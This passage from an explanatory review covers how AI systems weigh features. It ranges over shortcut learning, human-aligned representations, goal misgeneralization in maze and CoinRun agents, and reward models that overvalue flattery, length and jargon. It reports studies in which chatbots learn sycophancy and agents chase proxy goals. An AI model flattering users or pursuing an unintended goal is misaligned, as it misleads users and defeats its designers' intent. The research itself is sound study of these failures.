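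General ability only partly predicts the score. Across the models, the score correlated at 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks, but at only 0.36 with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. GPT-5.4 scored below some open models that do much worse on BIG-Bench Hard. FastText, a simple list of word vectors that predates modern language models, did surprisingly well.

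### Stated reasons, choices and internal similarities

Researchers can measure how a model weighs features by asking it, inferring the weights from its choices or calculating them from vectors. The three methods agree only partly, which suggests that a model's weights are not a single fixed property.

Freedman and Toni compared the reasons language models gave with the choices they made. The language models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four features, and named the feature that mattered most. The logistic model predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the language models named the feature with the largest estimated contribution to the choice, β_k d_k, only 61.0% of the time. The named feature differed from the one with the largest estimated contribution in 42% of cases where the top two features contributed about equally, compared with 11%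 where one was far ahead.

The researchers then took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one feature at a time from the descriptions. Removing the feature inferred from earlier choices changed the decision in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The weights estimated from choices were therefore a better guide to which features affected decisions, though the model's stated reasons were also informative.

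Models can also learn to report their weights more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices that followed randomly generated weights for features such as an apartment's ceiling height and natural light. The models never saw the weights, but when asked, they reported weights that correlated with the ones behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Before this training, the models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights, so common sense can't explain the result. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also made their reports more accurate for choices where the researchers hadn't instilled any weights.

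People also report their own weights imperfectly. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) considers why the qualities people say they want in an AI's answers may be only weakly related to the answers they rate highly. Its possible explanations include limited self-knowledge and priorities that change with the request.

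The link between choices and internal similarities is weaker. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) had eight models pick the two words most related to a given noun from lists of 16, until they had compared 5,000 nouns with one another. The similarities implied by a model's choices correlated at 0.43 with the similarities between its own vectors, averaged over layers. The correlation was only 0.18 when the models freely listed associated words instead. The average similarities inside the other seven models predicted a model's internal similarities much better, with a correlation of 0.74. Models of this kind evidently organize nouns in much the same way internally, and their answers reflect only part of that organization.

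Even two ways of asking a model for similarities can give different results. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts had much the same structure whether measured with feature lists, triplet comparisons or ratings of pairs, while the structure of a language model's concepts changed with the method. That model is very old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

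Numbers provide a clear test of whether the weights in similarity ratings carry over to decisions. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The ratings depended on two features: how close the numbers were in size, and how many digits would have to change to turn one into the other. The models then had to replace a chemical at 785 parts per million with one at 685 or 791. The right answer is 791, which is closer in size, but 685 shares more digits with 785.

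Digits alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet GPT-4o made fewer mistakes with the chemicals. It chose wrongly in 0.02% of the three-digit problems, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11%. A likely reason is that GPT-4o gives digits much less weight when the numbers are clearly quantities. When Marjieh and colleagues labelled the numbers as integers in the rating task, the influence of digits fell across the models, and the pattern of shared digits in GPT-4o's ratings largely disappeared.

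## Whether misweighting causes failures of generalization and robustness

A network that gives too much weight to backgrounds might fail to recognize a cow on a beach, but it is hard to show that the weight caused the failure. Many studies compare a large number of models and check whether those that agree more with people also make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar images. Such a correlation is weak evidence that misweighting causes the mistakes, because something else, such as more varied training data, could both increase agreement and reduce mistakes. The evidence is much stronger if researchers change only the weight a model gives one feature and find that the failures become more or less common.

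Retraining networks on human similarity judgments has made some of them better at learning from a few examples. Simpler experiments that change a network's training data show how a badly weighted feature leads to mistakes.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but doesn't define it. A network that relies on a shortcut does well on new images of the same kind as its training images but fails on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the right answer. For example, a network that recognizes animals by texture might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

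Networks sometimes rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label better. To explain this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is more available but less predictive than the core feature, which is the one the network ought to use.

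To vary the two properties separately, the researchers made artificial data. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label:

ρ = P(y = sign(z))

The network doesn't receive the two values directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s u_s + α_c z_c u_c

where u_s and u_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and α_s and α_c set how far each feature moves the input along its direction. Increasing α makes a feature more available without making it more predictive. Two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two inputs is roughly α_s² times the squared difference in z_s, plus α_c² times the squared difference in z_c. This is the weighted distance again, with α² as the feature weight. The experiment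 therefore changes the weights in the data and tests whether the network's answers follow.

Hermann and colleagues set the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the best possible classifier gives the core feature a coefficient about 2.5 times as large as the shortcut's. They tested each trained network on 900 points spread evenly over all combinations of the two features' values. They scored each network's reliance on the shortcut from −1, if its answers followed only the core feature, to 1, if they followed only the shortcut. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

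Eight-layer networks relied more on the more available feature when the two features were equally predictive. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward it than shallow ones. Networks with only linear units had relatively little bias.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified case mathematically, a very wide network with one hidden layer. If its units are linear, availability doesn't bias it towards either feature. If they are ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input, the network relies more on whichever feature has the larger value of αμ. Here μ is the feature's average value among examples labelled 1, and it rises with predictivity. If the core feature's predictivity is 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut's is 0.85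 (μ = 1.04), the network relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's α is 1.24 times the core feature's. If the shortcut's predictivity were only 0.6, its α would have to be about five times as large as the core feature's. The proof relies on several approximations, so it is a better guide to which feature the network will favour than to the size of the bias.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that shortcuts can dominate a network's output even when researchers control how far the boundary between classes is from the training examples. Another explanation for shortcuts, that training pushes this boundary as far from the examples as possible, is therefore incomplete.

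### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in images. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 labelled images of a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may help explain why networks depend on backgrounds, which often fill more of an image than the object does.

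The researchers also used Waterbirds, a set of images showing land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the networks mislabelled more of the birds whose background didn't match their type. The best possible classifier would have been affected much less.

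Next, they kept the background equally predictive but made it less available in the training images. They removed patches of it, turned it grey, blurred it, added noise, or enlarged the bird to cover more of it. The networks then relied more on the bird and made fewer mistakes when the background was wrong. The researchers found similar effects in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although they trained only its output layer on the birds.

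This is good causal evidence. The background predicted the label equally well before and after each change, so its predictivity can't explain why the mistakes became less common. Enlarging the bird is the least convincing change, because it also makes the bird easier to recognize, but the other changes don't alter the bird.

However, Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier, not with people. A person who had to learn the same labels from scratch might also use the background. The results show that a network makes avoidable mistakes when it gives a feature more weight than its predictivity justifies. They support the case for human weights only where people's weights are closer to the ideal than the networks' are, which is probably true for birds and backgrounds.

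### Learning from a teacher who sees things differently

Sucholutsky and Griffiths ask how much faster a student learns if it judges similarity the way the teacher does. Suppose the teacher knows where a new object, such as a cherry, belongs among objects they both already know. The teacher can only answer questions like "Is the cherry closer to the strawberry than to the toy car?", and each answer gives the student one bit of information. If teacher and student agree completely about similarity, the number of answers the student needs is proportional to d log n, where n is the number of known objects and d is the number of dimensions.

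Now suppose they disagree on a fraction ε of all such triplets. From the student's point of view, a fraction ε of the teacher's answers are wrong, and nothing shows which ones. It is as if the answers came down a noisy telephone line that flips each bit with probability ε. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, which is the largest amount of useful information that each bit can carry on average:

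C = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

H(ε) measures how uncertain the student is about whether the line has flipped a bit. When ε is 0.1, H(ε) is about 0.47, so each answer gives the student about 0.53 bits. The student then needs at least 1/0.53 (about 1.9) times as many answers.

| Triplets in dispute | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
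| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The last two rows repeat earlier ones because a student who knows that most of the answers are wrong can reverse them all. Very high and very low agreement are therefore equally good, and 50% agreement is the worst case. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that we can translate ordinary labels into triplets, so the number of labelled examples a network needs should depend on agreement in the same way. The theorem predicts a U shape if we plot how well networks learn from a few examples against how closely they agree with people.

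The theorem assumes that disagreements are random, but misweighting produces systematic ones. A student who gives colour too much weight will misplace the cherry whenever the question involves a red object of another kind. Asking more such questions won't average out the error, but a student who noticed the pattern could correct it by changing a single weight. The figures of 1.9 and 8.4 show how quickly the number of examples needed grows with random disagreement, but they aren't forecasts of how many a real network will need.

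### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, using the same six sets of photographs as Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. To measure few-shot learning, they trained simple classifiers on each network's vectors, using 1 to 80 labelled examples per CIFAR-100 category.

They also tested the networks on three difficult image collections. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that fool most ImageNet networks, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table shows the percentage of images that groups of five networks labelled correctly, with networks grouped by the correlation between their similarities and people's. The last column gives the correlation between alignment and accuracy across all the networks,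 controlling for ImageNet accuracy, as a range over three measures of alignment.

| | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned | Controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The gaps between the groups are large, and every row has the predicted U shape. But the group averages don't control for ImageNet accuracy, which correlates with accuracy on these collections at 0.81 to 0.86. Once the researchers controlled for it, alignment accounted for at most about 8% of the remaining variation (a correlation of 0.28).

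Alignment was more strongly linked to few-shot learning, where it predicted about 20% of the variation in networks' performance when they had just one example of each category. The link was weaker for small grey pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs people judged.

Controlling for ImageNet accuracy doesn't remove every possible common cause. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining a network on a larger version of ImageNet seemed to improve both alignment and few-shot learning, as did distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another one. The 491 networks also include dozens of EfficientNets and many other closely related networks, which often have similar scores, so they provide far fewer than 491 independent comparisons.

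Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data, being robust and generalizing well. Some of the least aligned networks did well, which supports "not necessary", but the correlations are too weak to justify "sufficient". The researchers also acknowledge that human-like similarities may not help in fields such as protein folding, where people's representations are a poor guide.

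### The left side of the U

The theorem can explain the left side of the U only if some networks disagree with people on more than half of all triplets. Such a network would be very strange, because it would tend to place two photographs of strawberries further apart than a strawberry and a bus.

Real networks don't seem to fall on the left side of the U, where scores are below chance. Among the networks Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2022, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet had one of the lowest scores. Without any fitting, it matched 37.0% of human odd-one-out choices, just above the third expected from guessing. That is roughly comparable to a score just above a half on the theorem's two-way questions, which puts the network near the bottom of the U.

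The U shape in the data therefore needs another explanation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested for it by measuring how far each network's alignment was from the average across networks, rather than from 50% agreement, so "low" alignment meant only lower than average. A group of networks that did well for unrelated reasons, but matched people slightly less than most, would produce the same curve. The right side of the U is more plausible, since it requires only that more agreement makes learning easier.

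### Setting the level of agreement directly

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* by controlling the level of agreement between a computer teacher and a human student. Each had a grid of the same items, but the researchers moved some items on one of the grids. The teacher revealed the label of one item from each category, choosing the items most helpful on its own grid, and the student had to label the rest.

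The 480 participants generally labelled more items correctly when the two grids were more alike. On the researchers' scale of alignment, a teacher with all its labels correct and an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the share of wrong labels in the analysis, after people had answered. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, because many people didn't expect this and used other strategies to guess the labels.

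Because the researchers set the alignment, this is direct evidence that agreement about similarity can help someone learn from very few examples. It is less direct evidence about feature weights, because changing the weights would stretch or squash the grid but leave every item in the same row and column, while this experiment moved items to new places. The students were also people, and a network might learn better or worse than they did from a mismatched teacher.

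### Robust networks that disagree with people

If networks needed human-like feature weights to be robust, the most robust ones should categorize images much as people do. In this research, "robust" often means only that a network resists adversarial examples. These are images with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that cause a network to mislabel them. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by including such images in its training data.

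In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four high-performing networks with this training. The most robust, Swin-L, correctly labelled 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 62.3% after a strong attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range.

The researchers used controversial stimuli, images on which two models disagree, to find where these networks differ from people. They say that in a 2020 study with small, simple images, people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one. But when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognizable, so people's answers showed little about where they would draw the line between two kinds of object.

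Reznik and colleagues therefore made their images with a pretrained image generator, which produces pictures that look like objects. For each pair of networks they chose two categories, such as a frog (A) and a race car (B), and searched for a picture x that made the following loss as small as possible:

L(x) = −log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x)

Here P₁(A | x) is the probability the first network gives to "frog", and P₂(B | x) is the probability the second gives to "race car". The loss is close to zero only if each network is confident in its own answer. Three images were generated for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories, giving 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, and ten people judged each image.

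Each network matched people's choices on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made using it and another network, about the 50% expected from guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people who judged an image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and each person had to agree with exactly one of them. The four networks' scores therefore had to average 50%, however human-like the networks were. But the design didn't force all four scores to be so close to that average. In the researchers' simulations, a network that chose between the categories as people do would have scored about 86% to 88%, and the others would have averaged below 50%. None of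 the real networks scored nearly that high.

The comparison is fairer with 17 other robust networks, which the researchers didn't use to make the images. On average, these networks matched an individual person's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people did. The images were designed to make robust networks disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

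The more robust of these 17 networks were not significantly closer to people, although a moderate relationship would be easy to miss with so few networks. There is good reason to expect little connection, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes very slightly, which doesn't directly teach it where the boundary between frogs and race cars should be in the large space between ordinary photographs.

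A network can therefore resist small changes to pixels without drawing its category boundaries where people do. The experiment doesn't show that misweighting is harmless, because it tested neither unusual backgrounds nor learning from a few examples. It also didn't identify which features led the networks and people to different answers. A picture halfway between a frog and a race car has no correct label, so a network that disagrees with people about it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

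## Whether misweighting causes wrong goals and values

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even if its training only ever rewarded it for doing the right thing. Suppose a program gets 10 points whenever it reaches a yellow line, and it estimates the value of an object from two features:

value = w_colour × (1 if yellow, otherwise 0) + w_shape × (1 if a line, otherwise 0)

During training the target is always a yellow line, so a program that gives yellow a weight of 9 and line shape a weight of 1 predicts the reward exactly as well as a program with those weights swapped. If the programs later have to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, the first will go to the gem and the second to the line. The hypothesis is that training is often consistent with several goals in this way, and that a system adopts the goal based on the features it weighs most, which may not be the goal people intended.

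*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that if two goals make the same behaviour optimal throughout training, the system may pursue the wrong one in new situations. The result doesn't predict which goal the system will pursue. There is direct evidence that feature weights determine this in small game-playing agents and in the models that score chatbots' answers. For the broader aims of advanced AI systems, the claim still rests on analogy.

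### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as a system behaving as though it had an unintended goal, even though it received correct feedback in training and can still achieve the intended goal. The definition excludes systems that break down in a new setting and systems whose designers rewarded the wrong thing. It requires only that the system's behaviour fit a goal, not that the goal exist anywhere inside the system.

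One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its instructions included ten sample dialogues in which the computer evaluated an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for the missing values. When the researchers asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The samples were consistent with both the goal of asking for whatever was missing and the goal of always asking something first.

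*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In the game CoinRun, an agent had to reach a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

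In another game, agents learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They still used the corner as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a fairly large region around it during training. The corner was then an imperfect clue, so the training data did distinguish between reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. This resembles shortcut learning in image networks.

Some wrong goals have causes other than misweighted features. Shah, Varma and colleagues also describe an agent that learned to chop trees and then cleared the whole forest. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster had always increased its reward, so it never learned to stop. It misjudged how far to pursue a goal, and calling that a misweighted feature would make the term too broad.

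### The yellow line and the yellow gem

The clearest test of feature weights is another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. The agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line blocked the way. The obvious interpretation is that it gave colour more weight than shape.

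Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and tested them on over 10 million episodes. In their first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents preferred the line. Most of them still moved through the maze efficiently.

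The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. With a black background, the objects look like this:

| | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
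| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies only on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to care about colour. Given a green line and the yellow gem, the same agent sees both, and the line looks exactly like its training target. If it picks the line, it seems to care about shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would show the opposite pattern. Nothing in the training favours either channel, so which one an agent relies on is arbitrary.

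To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had 100 agents choose between a red line and a green one, which indicates the channel each agent relied on. Their choices explained 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel seems to be the main cause but not the only one. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape rather than a channel. Of 512 other agents trained to reach a white line, only one both moved efficiently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

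The mazes are tiny and the colours artificially pure, so few real systems will make this particular mistake. But the experiment shows more generally that a description such as "the agent prefers colour" can be wrong even when it fits the original test perfectly. The agent's behaviour depended on a feature people don't have, because we see yellow as a single colour and aren't consciously aware of its red and green parts.

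### Whether human-like weights would have helped

An agent that saw colours as people do would at least have detected the red line, so its choice would have been a real trade-off between colour and shape. If every training run had also produced the same human-like weights, the designers could have predicted that choice by judging which object seemed more like the target.

Being able to predict an agent's choice doesn't mean that human-like weights would have prevented the mistake. If people would also have picked the yellow gem, human-like weights would have sent every agent to the wrong object. People usually follow shape when they name objects in cue conflict images, but neither study asked people to choose between the gem and the line. The designers' intended object couldn't be inferred from the rewards, so a person who learned the task from the same rewards would also have had to guess.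 Human-like weights help when the designers' unstated intention matches what most people would assume. That is probably common, since people often fill the gaps in each other's instructions, but nobody has tested it by training maze agents with human-like weights.

The remedies researchers have tested don't use human similarity judgments. The simplest is to include training situations that tell the two goals apart, as the 2% of CoinRun levels did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with cases where such situations are rare. If only one level in 1,000 separates the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most about 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's worst expected regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. Situations where the agent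 does badly then count for a lot, however rare they are. The paper proves that this objective is robust to goal misgeneralization, though agents trained with current approximations still sometimes learn the wrong goal.

### What reward models overvalue

Many chatbots learn how to behave from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the comparisons show which answer people preferred but not why. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the reward model has the same problem as the maze agent.

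A small excess weight can have a large effect once a chatbot trains on the scores. In the standard method, the best possible chatbot for a reward R gives answer y to question x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the chatbot before this training, and β controls how close the chatbot stays to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the chatbot originally flatters the user in 10% of its answers, flattery adds 0.2 to the reward, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 45%.

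In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) directly compared reward models' weights with people's preferences for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

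Four reward models and three language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The reward models disagreed with it in over 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness but only around 15% for lists. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

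Each pair got only three votes, so the human majority is unreliable and part of the 39.4% must be noise. The opposite signs of the two correlations are more convincing, because random voting would push the human correlation towards zero but wouldn't make it negative.

The results for flattery also show that reward models can match people's overall rate and still differ from them on many individual choices. The models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority about 40% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models agree with users' suggested answers. It found a significant bias towards agreeing in all five models, although the bias was much smaller in the four newer ones.

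Some of these preferences come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have learned strong preferences from slight tendencies in the data.

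When a chatbot learns to flatter from such a reward model, this is not goal misgeneralization as Shah, Varma and colleagues define it, because the feedback was wrong. The misweighting happens in the reward model, and the chatbot then learns to produce what that model scores highly.

### Changing the weights of a reward model

To correct the weights, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new comparisons in which a plain answer beat one that GPT-4o had rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. After further training on these, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

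However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen lists as often as people did and flattering answers slightly less often. The new comparisons always penalized the feature, so they lowered its weight whether or not it was too high. Matching human weights requires knowing how much weight people give a feature, as well as whether to raise or lower the model's weight.

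Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, changed the weights without retraining the model. In the reward models they studied, the last step multiplies a vector h, which represents the answer, by a list of weights w, so the score is w·h plus a constant. For each unwanted feature they found a direction C in which h changes as the feature does. They then replaced w with

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

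When λ is 1, the new weights remove the influence of the direction C completely, and smaller values only reduce it. The method sets λ separately for each feature and limits how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary comparisons.

One of their tests consists of pairs in which people preferred the shorter, less formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with people on only 33% of these pairs on average, which is worse than guessing. After the researchers corrected several features at once, the average rose by 18 points to about 51%. The test includes only pairs where a preference for long answers fails, so the low starting score isn't typical of the models' overall accuracy.

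The researchers also trained two small language models with the original and the edited version of one reward model. The edited version led to less padding and flattery, with answers of similar quality. *From Constitutions to Control* reports a similar result for a reward model whose features and weights people can read directly. The reward model's weight for flattery was positive, although the written principles behind its training data discourage flattery. Penalizing flattery made the resulting models less sensitive to whether users had said they liked or disliked a text.

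These are the strongest demonstrations that misweighted features cause unwanted behaviour, because the researchers changed the weights and the behaviour changed as a result. However, Liu, Miao and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge the answers, and language-model judges have their own biases, as the human comparison above showed.

Correcting one weight can also make another feature more influential. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token (roughly, every word) in its answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more trivia questions wrong. The same training without the penalty caused neither the added confidence nor the extra errors. They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so a model that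 can no longer raise its score with long answers will raise it with confident ones.

They also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere. To tell the two apart, researchers have to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among a model's own answers, and then measure several features of the results. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. *BiasReducer*, published later, partly meets this requirement because it measured padding, flattery and quality after training.

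### Learning moral judgments from similarities

Reward models are evidence that wrong weights can cause harm, but not that judging similarity the way people do helps a system learn human values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether it does, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". One group of people rated how similar the actions were, and another rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and compassion.

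A simple learning program then chose actions and received approximately the human rating of each as its reward. It couldn't read the descriptions. All it had was a table of how similar the actions were, taken either from people or from one of a range of language models. In the researchers' simplest analysis, the program predicts the ratings of new actions with

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the ratings it has learned, K holds the similarities among the actions it has tried, and K* holds the similarities between those actions and the new ones. If the program has learned that stealing a quarter is bad, it will predict a low rating for anything the table places close to stealing a quarter. A table that groups actions by the length of their descriptions will spread the lesson to the wrong ones.

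The program spent 1,000 rounds learning about 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Programs generally chose better-rated new actions when the language model that supplied their similarities agreed more with people. The correlation between agreement and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. More agreement brought no benefit for the difficulty of an action, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

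The correlations alone could reflect general differences between good and bad language models, but two experiments make this less likely. In one, the researchers gradually changed each model's similarities towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. In the other, they compared human similarities with similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. In 1,000 choices among new actions, the program made about 18 immoral choices with the human similarities and 438 with the length-based ones. When the reward depended on length instead, the length-based similarities worked better during learning, so human-like similarities are useful for learning human values rather than for learning in general.

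This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a very artificial learner. The program couldn't change its similarities, whereas a neural network can learn to give more weight to a feature it had barely represented. People may also have judged two actions to be similar partly because both seemed wrong. If so, the human similarities already contained some of the moral judgments the program was supposed to learn. The ten scales also aren't independent tests, because they all used the same 50 actions.

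When the researchers gave the task to nine chatbots in words, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between agreement and average rating was only 0.1. Presumably, the chatbots had already learned enough about morality that better similarities could not help much on this task.

Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful for value alignment "although not sufficient", and their formula shows why. Reversing the sign of every rating in y reverses every prediction in ŷ but leaves the similarities in K and K* unchanged. A program with perfectly human similarities would learn to prefer cruelty just as efficiently if cruelty earned the reward. The experiment set the program's aim, and the similarities affected only how well it applied that aim to new actions. Two chess players can likewise agree about which features of a position matter while wanting opposite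 results.

### Inferring what someone wants

People can't rate everything, so an AI system may have to infer their values from what they do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that this fails if the system and the person understand the situation differently. Someone who stands in a bike lane probably hasn't noticed it, but an observer who assumes everyone knows about bike lanes might conclude the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

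The researchers tested this idea with simulated people walking through mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks had light blue notches that people could walk through. A person who ignored the difference between light and dark blue, in effect giving it a weight of zero, would treat the whole block as a wall. In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but didn't notice the notches. They reached pink in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two, where the only way to pink was through a notch.

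We can work out roughly what an observer should conclude. Suppose people go to their preferred goal 95% of the time if they think they can reach both, and always go to yellow if they think pink is out of reach. The probability of seeing pink once and then yellow twice is:

| | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
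| Doesn't notice them | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

One observer starts with no opinion about the preference but assumes that everyone notices the notches. This observer uses only the top row and concludes with 95% confidence that the person prefers yellow. A second observer starts by considering all four possibilities equally likely and concludes with 91% confidence that the person prefers pink. Rane and colleagues found the same pattern with their full models. The model that inferred only the preference was confidently wrong, while the one that also inferred what the person had noticed was right. Of 100 human participants, 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases.

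The experiment shows that a difference in concepts can produce a badly wrong inference about values. It doesn't support calling shared concepts a "prerequisite", because the simpler model did not make this error when the demonstrator understood the notches. Rane and colleagues also told their model in advance which feature people might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features.

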